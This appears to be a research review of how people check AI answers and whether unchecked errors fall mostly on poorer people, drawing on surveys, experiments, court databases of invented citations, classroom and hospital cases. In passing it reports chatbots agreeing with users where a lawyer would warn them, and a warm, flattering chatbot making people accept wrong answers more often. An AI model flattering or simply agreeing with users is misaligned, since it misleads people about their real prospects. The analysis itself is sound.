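Questions about evictions, benefits and medical treatment are more worrying. A mistake can harm a poor person as much as a rich one, or more, so the poor person has at least as much reason to check. But a good check may require money they don't have or knowledge they never had a chance to gain. If no free or simple check exists, unchecked answers will be concentrated among the people an error would hurt most, even if they understand the risk.

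## Who checks AI answers in practice

Most people who use AI say they check its answers at least sometimes. They mean different things by checking, and their checks often miss errors. Researchers know much less about whether richer or better-educated people check more.

### What people say they do

Kelley and colleagues surveyed US adults with an open question about whether they checked generative AI's output and, if so, why and how. Of 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% said they always checked.

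These figures are shares of people, not of answers. Someone who checks one answer in fifty counts toward the 75%, and so does someone who checks half. If everyone asked the same number of questions, the share of answers that people check could be anywhere from about 13% to about 75%.

People also meant different things by "check". A quarter said they compared the output with other sources, usually a search engine or a website. Others read it for grammar, tone or relevance, which wouldn't reveal a factual error such as a wrong filing deadline.

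The reasons people gave correspond closely to the quantities in the rule for a single answer.

| Quantity | Reasons to check | Reasons not to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes, V and D | The topic matters, the work is for a client, or a mistake would be embarrassing | The task is unimportant or just for fun |
| Error rate, ε | AI has been wrong before, or this answer looks odd | AI has usually been right, or it draws on the whole internet |
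| Cost of a check, c | None reported | Checking takes time and defeats the purpose of using AI |

One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some checked because their employer required it, and some checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI.

These answers support the rule as a description of how people think about checking. They don't show which reason matters most, because Kelley and colleagues counted few of the reasons, and people may describe a sensible policy that they don't follow. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only then will miss errors that look plausible.

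*Alignment Debt* reports even more checking in Kenya and Nigeria, where 84.6% of 411 AI users said they compared answers with an outside source, most often Google. But the researchers recruited participants through social media and professional networks. About 95% of them were under 35, 85% had education beyond secondary school, and 79% used AI every day. The figure may be quite different for older or less educated users.

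Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. The rule predicts this if the first group believed the error rate was higher. Checking could also have led to the complaints, since people who check more will find more mistakes.

A poor internet connection makes checking harder, so it should lead people to check less. People who complained of weak signals or slow loading checked less often (80.7% compared with 87.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be between zero and about 14 percentage points. The survey also ran online, so it probably missed the people with the worst connections.

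### What browser logs and Reddit posts show

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did rather than relying on self-reports. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could open a Google search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the sites they visited.

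Eighty-two people visited a non-AI website for all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did for some questions but not others. People checked right and wrong answers about equally often, presumably because the wrong ones didn't look wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a website, while those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to.

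Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the user, not the answer. But the simple rule predicts much the same pattern. All six questions had the same stakes and took a similar effort to look up, so a person who thought the chatbot equally reliable on all of them should have checked either all or none. People with different beliefs about ε would then have split into two groups. To test whether checking is a fixed habit, an experiment would have to give the same people both trivial and important questions.

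The extra payment was too small to explain why so many people checked. Participants earned £12.50 an hour, and the additional £0.10 a question equalled about half a minute's pay. They may have wanted to be right, or the search button and the tracking may have encouraged them. Many people abandoned the study when they learned about the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

Yazan and colleagues afterwards asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Judging by their answers, 33 always checked, 115 checked under certain conditions, and 51 didn't mention checking. In the logs, however, 82 people looked up every question. The two measures aren't fully comparable, since someone might look up everything but describe only what made them doubt an answer. Still, people seem to describe their checking as more selective than it is.

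People have more at stake in a legal matter than in a laboratory question about elephants and dolphins. For *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal matters. In 17.3% of these accounts, the writer reported an independent check, such as asking a professional, consulting an authoritative source or comparing several AI models. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice before acting on it. At least 63% of the accounts mentioned neither.

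The share of these people who acted on unchecked advice may be lower than 63%, because someone describing a fight with a landlord may not think to mention that they looked up the law. Owens and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on unchecked action. The 17.3% doesn't contradict the 75% in the US survey, because the 17.3% are people who mentioned a check in one particular case, while the 75% are people who say they ever check.

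Asking Reddit is also a check of uncertain quality. In the three law forums in the study, 66% of comments discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the three forums about AI tools. But about 95% of the comments came from the AI forums, where a person who posts may get plenty of encouragement but little legal scrutiny.

### Do higher stakes make people check more?

The rule predicts more checking when a mistake would have worse consequences. The Reddit accounts may seem not to fit because people with legal problems often face expensive checks as well as high stakes. Experiments can separate the two by changing only the consequences of a wrong answer.

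In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants about small details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions on which the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. The table shows the results for people who had access to the AI.

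| Experiment | Requests for advice, of six | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 5.44 | 1% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 4.93 | 2% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 5.27 | 2% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 4.53 | 8% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | Advice always shown | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | Advice always shown | 7% | 14% |

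Even small sums made people rely on the AI less, which is the direction the rule predicts. But the experiments measured whether people asked for advice and followed it, not whether they checked it.

The effect was also too small to prevent losses. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, participants with the AI and money at stake lost an average of about six cents per question, although they could have declined to answer at no cost. Their average confidence score was 73.5, compared with 37.7 for people with the same stakes but no AI. They apparently thought the AI was much more accurate than it was, and higher stakes give people a reason to be careful but no information about the error rate.

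Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted an AI that was making mistakes became less accurate but more confident. Paying them for accuracy or putting them under time pressure did not eliminate this effect. Shaw and Nave call the underlying behavior "cognitive surrender". *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) explains the term as adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny, and contrasts it with using a calculator for one step of a problem.

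Higher stakes may increase reliance on wrong AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images on their own, then again with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild, and they could lose some or all of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and they could lose some or all of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

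The high-stakes group spent longer on each image when they had the AI's advice, but they followed more of its wrong advice and were no more accurate overall. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct judgment when the AI disagreed, but only in the low-stakes group. Johnson suggests that people under pressure deferred to the AI because they couldn't confirm their own judgments.

This would fit the rule if extra effort barely raised the detection rate. Participants could look at an image for longer, but they had no expert or reference answer to consult. The result is tentative because the sample was small and the difference in stakes may not have felt large, since both groups rated the task equally important. In both sets of experiments, higher stakes seem to have made people more careful, as the rule predicts. People with access to AI gave fewer wrong answers to the film questions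 as a result, but Johnson's participants were no more accurate.

### Cheaper checks and more accurate AI

Some older experiments found that people are more likely to check an AI's answer when checking takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI. People followed less of its wrong advice when an explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze.

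*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

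In the model's terms, the new display lowered c and left η about the same. The time saved is useful in itself. But people who feel more confident may think the check has become more reliable, and act on answers that are too risky to accept after such a check.

People also seem to put in less effort when the AI is better. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave professional recruiters AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, better AI can lower the quality of work in this way when the worker has less at stake than the employer.

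Lijo's AI reviewer also checked less when the stated error rate was lower. At a rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it led to an expected 30 minutes of later trouble. The reviewer checked every line in 54% of these cases.

Lijo also found that false information about the error rate did harm only by making the reviewer check less. In all 20 reviews where the misinformed reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. People often do worse than this when they check.

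### Checking without finding the error

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still act on a mistake. Many experiments measure only reliance, so their results don't show whether a person who acted on a wrong answer failed to check it or checked it and missed the error.

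Yazan and colleagues logged participants' browsing and found that websites were the most common way to check, but people who visited more of them were no more accurate. The design of the experiment probably explains much of this, because the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answer to each question from the most common misleading answers in search results.

A user who doubted the chatbot's answer of elephants to the mirror question could easily find a website that repeated it. Researchers reported in 2001 that dolphins recognised themselves in mirrors and in 2006 that elephants did, but the elephant study became more famous, and many websites call it the first. Checking such a website has a low detection rate because it shares the chatbot's mistake, as two AI models can share one. Looking up a filing deadline on a court's own website should work much better.

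Yazan and colleagues think participants also stopped checking too soon. The chatbot's answer was the first one they saw, and many thought it was enough to find a single source that agreed with it. The researchers cite five earlier experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate than those who didn't, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check answers. The evidence for that advice is weak, because a given participant was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. Those who used several tools may have been better at the task for some other reason, so copying them might not help others.

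Participants who were more familiar with AI and chatbots were no more likely to look things up, but they gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. They seemed to check more effectively, which supports treating η as a property of the person as well as of the check.

The chatbot's tone also mattered at the same stage. Half the participants used a warm version that began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. The warm version had no detectable effect on how often participants checked answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways people who are choosing between conflicting sources. The effect on accuracy was not statistically significant, so the practical harm is uncertain.

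Experiments on how well people check AI answers can also give a misleading picture of how many people check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers about articles with the help of different kinds of supporting information. The researchers excluded an article from a participant's results if the participant hadn't opened enough of this information, and replaced anyone with two or more exclusions. That makes sense for comparing the kinds of information, but the results describe people who check, and many everyday users don't.

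### Do income and education make a difference?

The theory predicts that income affects checking differently depending on the stakes and the price of a check. Testing this would require data on who checks which answers, and there appears to be very little.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) lists the published questions and results from its February survey. The questions cover how often people use chatbots and for what, but none is about checking the answers. Among chatbot users, 42% had asked for medical advice, where a mistake could do serious harm. Some 37% were very or extremely confident in their ability to use chatbots, but someone can use a chatbot easily without being able to tell when it is wrong.

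Kelley and colleagues report that demographic details, including household income, accounted for less than 4% of the variation in people's trust in AI and their beliefs about how often it makes mistakes. The analysis did not cover checking, so it doesn't show whether rich and poor people check equally often. Even if two people agree that a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, only one of them may be able to afford a lawyer to check its advice.

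The other studies don't show how checking varies with education. Only 15% of the participants in Kenya and Nigeria had no education beyond secondary school, and the published results don't compare their checking with that of the other participants. Two-thirds of the participants in the browser experiment had at least a bachelor's degree, and Yazan and colleagues left education out of their statistical models.

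Owens and colleagues argue that AI moves the work of checking legal advice onto the people least equipped to do it. A professional adviser has training and answers for mistakes, while a chatbot's user has to judge the advice alone. The argument is plausible and fits the prediction that unchecked answers will be concentrated among poorer people when a good check requires money or expertise. But the Reddit accounts don't include the writers' incomes, so they can't show whether poorer people checked less than richer ones with similar problems.

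Some evidence suggests that checking takes more effort for some users. Kelley and colleagues cite a study in which blind people using AI in spreadsheets compared sources and used search engines much as sighted people do, but the process was more complex for them. Their c for the same answer could therefore be higher than that of sighted people with as much money and knowledge of the subject.

Kelley and colleagues could use their US survey for a first test of whether income affects checking, because they recorded household income and classified 890 descriptions of checking. It would take another survey to find out whether any differences were in trivial questions or in ones where an unchecked mistake could lead to someone losing their home.

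## Where unchecked errors have been found: courts, classrooms and clinics

To find out whether unchecked errors fall mostly on people with few resources, researchers would have to measure four things for each group: how many AI answers people use, how often those answers are wrong, how often and how well people check them, and how much each missed error costs. If someone uses n answers, checks a random share q of them and catches an error with probability η, their expected damage is

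n × ε × (1 − qη) × D.

Suppose 5% of an AI's answers are wrong. People in one group check half of their answers and catch 90% of the errors in those they check. People in a second group check a fifth and catch half of the errors in those. For every 100 answers used, each person in the first group acts on 2.75 errors and each person in the second acts on 4.5. If people in the first group use 300 answers each while people in the second use 100, those in the first act on more errors, 8.25 each. But people in the second group are harmed more overall if each error does them twice as much harm.

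Courts offer unusually good evidence of unchecked errors in case citations, because opponents and judges look up the cited cases, and judges often publish what they find.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI systems made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. In one Alabama case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited nonexistent cases, and the defendants pointed this out. The judge noted the false citations but imposed no penalty, and dismissed the suit for a different reason.

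*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Delays in adding cases probably explain some of the latest drop, since the database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 it lists for the fourth quarter.

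People who represent themselves in court account for most of the US cases. Pfefferkorn downloaded the database in October 2025 and gave the first count of them in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* gives the split for June 2026, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the entries again in October.

| Count | US cases | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
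|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | 274 | 58% | 42% |
| UNC Law Library, June 2026 | 1,058 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Vaquill, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |

The split has hardly changed, although the number of cases has grown more than fivefold. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving self-represented litigants and 18% as involving lawyers.

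Pfefferkorn's 114 cases involved 129 firms and public offices. Half were lawyers working alone, another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000. She suggests that busy lawyers with little support find it hard to check everything, which would mean that their c is high. But she describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If those practices file most of the documents, they would account for most of the cases even if they were as careful as large firms.

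### Why these counts are not error rates

The same problem affects the comparison between lawyers and self-represented litigants. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one self-represented party, compared with about three-quarters of cases in state courts. If these were also the self-represented shares of everyone filing documents, Vaquill's count would imply that self-represented litigants appear in the database, relative to their numbers, about four times as often as lawyers based on the federal figure, but half as often based on the state figure.

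The database includes both federal and state cases, so neither comparison is right. About two-thirds of the US cases in June were federal, although state courts handle the vast majority of civil cases. The database therefore probably misses many state decisions.

Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of filings that people prepared with AI, including those without mistakes, and nobody knows that number. If self-represented litigants use AI more often than lawyers do, they could have more cases in the database while making fewer errors per AI-assisted filing.

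Lawyers and self-represented litigants may also differ in how often their errors are caught. Suppose each group files 1,000 documents containing an invented citation, and opponents and judges notice 60% of those from self-represented litigants but 30% of those from lawyers. The database would then show twice as many cases from self-represented litigants, although both groups made the same number of errors. Judges tend to give self-represented filings extra attention. But if neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to spot an invented citation. One federal judge, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, recalled a brief that seemed sensible at first but cited nonexistent cases.

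An invented case is also one of the easier errors to prove. If a chatbot gives the tenant the wrong deadline and the tenant loses by default, the court has no reason to mention AI. The error would then be missing from the database, although it could harm the tenant more than a false citation would.

Self-represented litigants probably miss more errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. It bases this on what judges have written rather than on measurements of how often people check.

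The consequences of a caught error vary widely. Many self-represented litigants receive only a warning, and at least 24 in the US had been fined by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. But an Oregon appeals court dismissed one woman's request for review because she had submitted fabricated citations. A lawyer who makes the mistake may pay the fine, but the client's case can suffer.

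Not all self-represented litigants are poor. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes an engineering manager at Google, probably not short of money, who used AI to sue four universities after approaching about 80 lawyers and legal organizations and finding none that would take the cases. The court records show that people without lawyers account for most of the known US cases. They don't show that these people make more errors per AI-assisted filing than lawyers do, or that the errors fall mainly on the poor.

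### Did more people get into court?

Some of these litigants might never have reached a court without AI. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

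The increase came from people bringing lawsuits, not people being sued. It was much larger in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the complaint, than in areas such as patents. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints from self-represented people and lawyers through an AI-text detector. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Prisoners presumably have less access to chatbots, so their petitions give some idea of what would have happened without AI. Self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 points after adjustment for earlier trends.

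None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship may be responsible, since people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but Shah and Levy found slightly fewer. Hardship could still push some people to sue. Georgetown Law also points to weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025. That would better explain an increase in plaintiffs, but the share had already reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024.

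Georgetown Law also doubts the AI detector, because such tools can wrongly flag text by non-native English speakers. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain much of the later rise. But the sample included too few self-represented people to show whether the detector works equally well on their writing.

Zhang and colleagues explain how AI could bring people into court. In their model, a person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, sue without one or give up. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone acting alone wins 20% of the time. Writing the documents takes $1,500 worth of effort without AI and $300 with it.

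| Value of the claim | Best choice without AI | Best choice with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,500 | Give up | Give up |
| $1,500 to $7,500 | Give up | Sue alone |
| $7,500 to $11,250 | Sue alone | Sue alone |
| $11,250 to $14,250 | Hire a lawyer | Sue alone |
| Above $14,250 | Hire a lawyer | Hire a lawyer |

AI leads people with small claims to go to court. It also leads some people with larger claims to do without a lawyer, which reduces their chance of winning from 60% to 20%. They are still better off on average because they save the lawyer's fee.

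This depends on people knowing their chances. Someone with a $20,000 claim should hire the lawyer, for an expected gain of $6,000. If a chatbot convinces them that they have a 40% chance of winning alone, they will expect to gain $7,700 by going alone, but their true expected gain is $3,700. Cohen-Sasson, who studied the same rise in self-representation in *The New Pro Se* (2026), told Law360 Pulse that chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer might have warned them that their case was weak.

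The number of cases brought by lawyers didn't fall much, if at all, so many of the self-represented plaintiffs are probably new to the courts. But some could have left lawyers who then took on new clients. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet established whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed.

Entering court is also different from getting a good result. Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

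| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The mix of outcomes changed little, but because there were more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. If many of these people would not otherwise have sued, AI may have helped them get something. The data don't include the size of the settlements, and cases that take longer could turn out differently.

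Cohen-Sasson found that, among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints whose style suggested AI use, compared with 53.6% of other complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. This doesn't show that AI errors caused the dismissals, because AI may have made it easier to file weak cases, and the study didn't check whether the citations were real. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have about 30 citations to check instead of 22.

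The increase doesn't seem to have come mainly from the poorest people. Plaintiffs who can't afford the filing fee can ask for a waiver. Complaints with signs of AI use were about as likely as others to come with a waiver, and the overall share of self-represented plaintiffs with waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with Cohen-Sasson's average filings per quarter, these shares imply that filings with waivers rose by about 30% and those without by about 70%. Poor people probably gained some access to court, but less than others did.

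### Study materials checked by a tutor

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, came close to a direct experimental test of whether checking answers in advance helps people who find it hard to check for themselves. They studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university, with one half on microeconomics and the other on macroeconomics. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn course documents into podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant corrected this material before students saw it, and it carried a label saying that someone had checked it.

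Students received nothing similar for microeconomics that year, or for either half the year before. Each year had 85 students, so the study covers 170 students and 340 marks. The table gives average marks out of 50.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics (checked AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |

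The estimated benefit is 2.34 marks, the difference between the two changes. More than two-thirds of it comes from the decline in microeconomics marks. Dang and Nguyen therefore describe the materials as protecting students from a decline, which assumes that macroeconomics marks would also have fallen without them.

The weakest students gained most. About three-quarters of the average benefit came from the bottom fifth of marks. The share of students scoring below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class mark, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in macroeconomics and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in microeconomics, so macroeconomics saw a relative fall of 24.7 percentage points. When the researchers excluded the five students with the lowest macroeconomics marks in 2023/24, the relative fall was still about 21 points, but the average benefit fell to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant.

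Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics because macroeconomics had better materials. That would raise macroeconomics marks and lower microeconomics marks, even if nobody learned more overall. Dang and Nguyen found no clear sign of this but couldn't rule it out.

More importantly, the study didn't compare checked with unchecked materials. Weaker students might have gained just as much from the podcasts and practice questions without the tutor's corrections. The tutor found the first drafts usable but not good enough to release, so some errors or poor explanations would have reached students without the check. Nobody measured how many students would have noticed them, or how many marks those students would have lost.

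The resource the participants lacked was knowledge of economics. Dang and Nguyen didn't link marks to income, so the weak students who gained may not have been poor. In interviews, some students with paid jobs, long commutes or English as a second language said the materials helped them, but the researchers couldn't tell how these students' marks compared with everyone else's.

The tutor took about 2.5 hours to produce and check all five weeks of material, or 1.8 minutes per student. In a class of 300, the same work would take half a minute per student, because the time depends on the amount of material and not on the number of students. The study therefore shows that checking material before students use it can take very little time per person. It also suggests that weaker students may benefit most from checked materials, but it doesn't show that unchecked errors had been hurting them.

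To find that out, Dang and Nguyen propose that a university randomly give some students the corrected materials and others the first drafts, then compare results for strong and weak students. The university would have to decide whether it was fair to give students material it knew might contain mistakes.

### Testing AI tools in hospitals

A hospital that tests an AI tool on its own patients' records is also checking upstream, and the cost per patient again depends on how many people benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $100,000 and prevents an average of $10 of damage per patient. The test is worth running at a hospital that will use the tool on 50,000 patients, where it costs $2 per patient, but not at one that will use it on 2,000, where it costs $50 per patient. Patients at a small hospital could therefore face more untested AI even if its managers are just as careful.

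Small hospitals could share the cost of testing a tool or rely on a larger hospital's test. But the results may not apply to every hospital, because the tool's performance can vary with the patients, the equipment and how staff record information.

A hospital's wealth could matter separately from its size. A poor hospital, like the tenant who can't afford the lawyer, may be unable to pay for a test that would prevent more damage than it costs. But it may also be slower to buy AI tools, in which case its patients would face fewer AI errors. A comparison that counted tests but not AI use could therefore give the wrong answer.

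Studies of how doctors use AI don't settle whether doctors in poorer hospital systems check its answers less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used data on radiologists from a single hospital system, so they couldn't compare systems. Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment comparing radiologists with and without AI help, but they didn't compare hospitals that had tested a tool with hospitals that had not.

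Data on which hospitals test their tools would help show who is harmed, but researchers would also need to know how thorough the tests were, what hospitals changed because of them, and how many errors still reached patients. Without comparing hospitals on these points, the clinical studies cannot show whether unchecked errors mainly affect patients at poorer hospitals.

### Do some people get worse answers?

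People can also suffer more errors because they receive worse answers. They might use a less accurate free model, ask in a language for which the model had little training data, or describe a problem in a way that leads the model to the wrong rule. In each case, ε would differ between groups even if they checked equally often.

The test by Artificial Analysis found that some models are wrong much more often than others, but it doesn't show who uses which model or whether free versions make more mistakes than paid ones.

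Lawyers who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its answers. Pfefferkorn cites an earlier study by colleagues at Stanford University that found frequent errors in AI research tools sold to lawyers by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, as well as in GPT-4. In Vaquill's count of US cases involving lawyers, the tool was named in 117. About 57 of these involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which tools make errors more often, because far more people may use ChatGPT.

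AI can help people with limited English even if it makes more mistakes for them. The Google manager, who speaks English as a second language, told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" because it let him draft legal documents and follow court procedure. His account is about what AI added to his other options, so it doesn't show whether he received more wrong answers than a native speaker would have.

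An experiment in Kenya suggests that people can get unequal results from similar AI answers. Otis and colleagues, as described by Dang and Nguyen, gave entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Those whose businesses were already doing well did better with it, while those whose businesses were doing badly did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. This is closer to evidence of concentration than anything in the court data because it compares stronger and weaker users of the same AI. But business advice is rarely just right or wrong, and the weaker entrepreneurs may have lacked the money or staff to carry out good advice rather than the skill to recognize it.

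To measure differences in ε, researchers would have to ask each model the same questions in several languages and in the words that different people would naturally use. They would score all the answers against the same answer key. They should count refusals separately, because getting no answer and getting a wrong one cause different losses. They would then need to observe how many of the wrong answers people caught. If one group's answers were wrong 8% of the time and another's 4%, the first group would have to catch half of its errors to match the error rate the second would have without checking.

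## Policies that change who checks and who pays

Unchecked errors reach people because checking takes too much time or money, because it catches too few errors, or because the party that could check most easily isn't harmed by the errors. A policy can change any of these conditions, but someone has to pay for it, and some policies could leave people who can't check worse off.

### Better instructions, sources and tools

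Many chatbots carry a general warning about mistakes. In their US survey, Kelley and colleagues showed people sample messages and asked them to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. The phrase "AI can make mistakes" was marked helpful 1.5 times as often as unhelpful. For "Verify the results", in the same message, the ratio was 4 to 1.

The rule for a single answer suggests why. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so the warning doesn't help them decide whether ε is 1% or 30%, and it doesn't make checking easier. An instruction such as "compare this date with the one on your county court's website" can lower c by saving the user a search for a source, and raise η by pointing to a good one. Some respondents asked to be told how to check quickly and which topics AI gets wrong most often.

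Kelley and colleagues recommend replacing vague, repeated warnings with clear instructions for checking. But they measured which messages people liked, not whether the messages made people check. Respondents also liked hearing that AI is "constantly improving", and the researchers, three of whom work for Google, suggest that companies tell users this. That message could lead users to assume a lower error rate and check less. A company could test for this effect by showing different messages to different users and counting how many errors each group catches.

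A message costs the company almost nothing, but the user still does all the checking. Companies can take on some of that work by linking each claim to the passage that supports it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) similarly proposes that authors of scientific papers publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, mapping its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and showing which support or contradict each other. At present, every reader who wants to check a paper has to work out from scratch which evidence supports which claim.

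If a blueprint takes an author six hours to write and saves each reader half an hour, twelve readers together save as much time as the author spent. But because the savings go to readers, few authors may bother unless journals require it. Ma also acknowledges that breaking an argument into parts takes expert judgment.

Honest statements of uncertainty help people who have time to check only a few answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a small charity can check 200. If it picks them at random, it will find about 10 errors. If the AI system marks 200 answers as doubtful and these include 40 of the errors, the charity can find all 40. However, the seller may lose customers to a rival whose answers sound more certain. The charity is also worse off if the system fails to mark the errors and the charity trusts the unmarked answers.

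These tools help some people more than others. A link to a statute may cut a lawyer's check from ten minutes to one. A tenant who can't interpret the statute gains nothing from the link, but a plain-language page from the court would help. If a company offers its checking tools only to paying customers, checking will be as hard as before for people who can't afford the subscription.

### One check for many users

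Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question and get the same answer. The answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong one costs each person $100. Each person's expected loss is $1, so nobody should pay $5 for a check. Yet one careful $500 check, made before anyone sees the answer, would cost 5 cents per user and prevent expected losses of $10,000.

Every user would gain from paying the 5 cents, but each would gain slightly more if the others paid. So voluntary contributions may fall short, which is one reason *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues for treating the means of verification as a public good. A court, a charity or the seller could also pay for the check. The tutor who corrected economics materials for a whole class in under two minutes per student made this kind of check.

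People who share an answer also share its errors. In 99 cases out of 100 nobody loses anything, but in the other case all 10,000 people lose $100 each, or $1 million in total. If the shared check misses the error, they will all act on it, perhaps more confidently because they know someone checked.

The check also covers only the text the checker saw. A chatbot usually writes a new answer each time, and one version may be right while another is wrong. To deliver the approved answer, the company has to store it or make the chatbot quote it. The company also has to pay for another check when the law changes.

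Checking is harder to justify for personal answers. If the 10,000 people ask 10,000 different questions, checking every answer at $5 each would cost $50,000 and prevent only $10,000 in losses. A shared check that costs $500 is worthwhile only if more than 500 people use the answer, or more than 50 if a mistake costs $1,000 instead of $100. At $100 a mistake, 200 people asking the question in a particular language would have expected losses of $200, less than the cost of the check. People with unusual problems or uncommon languages would then have to rely on unchecked answers, unless a public body decided that fairness justified the extra cost.

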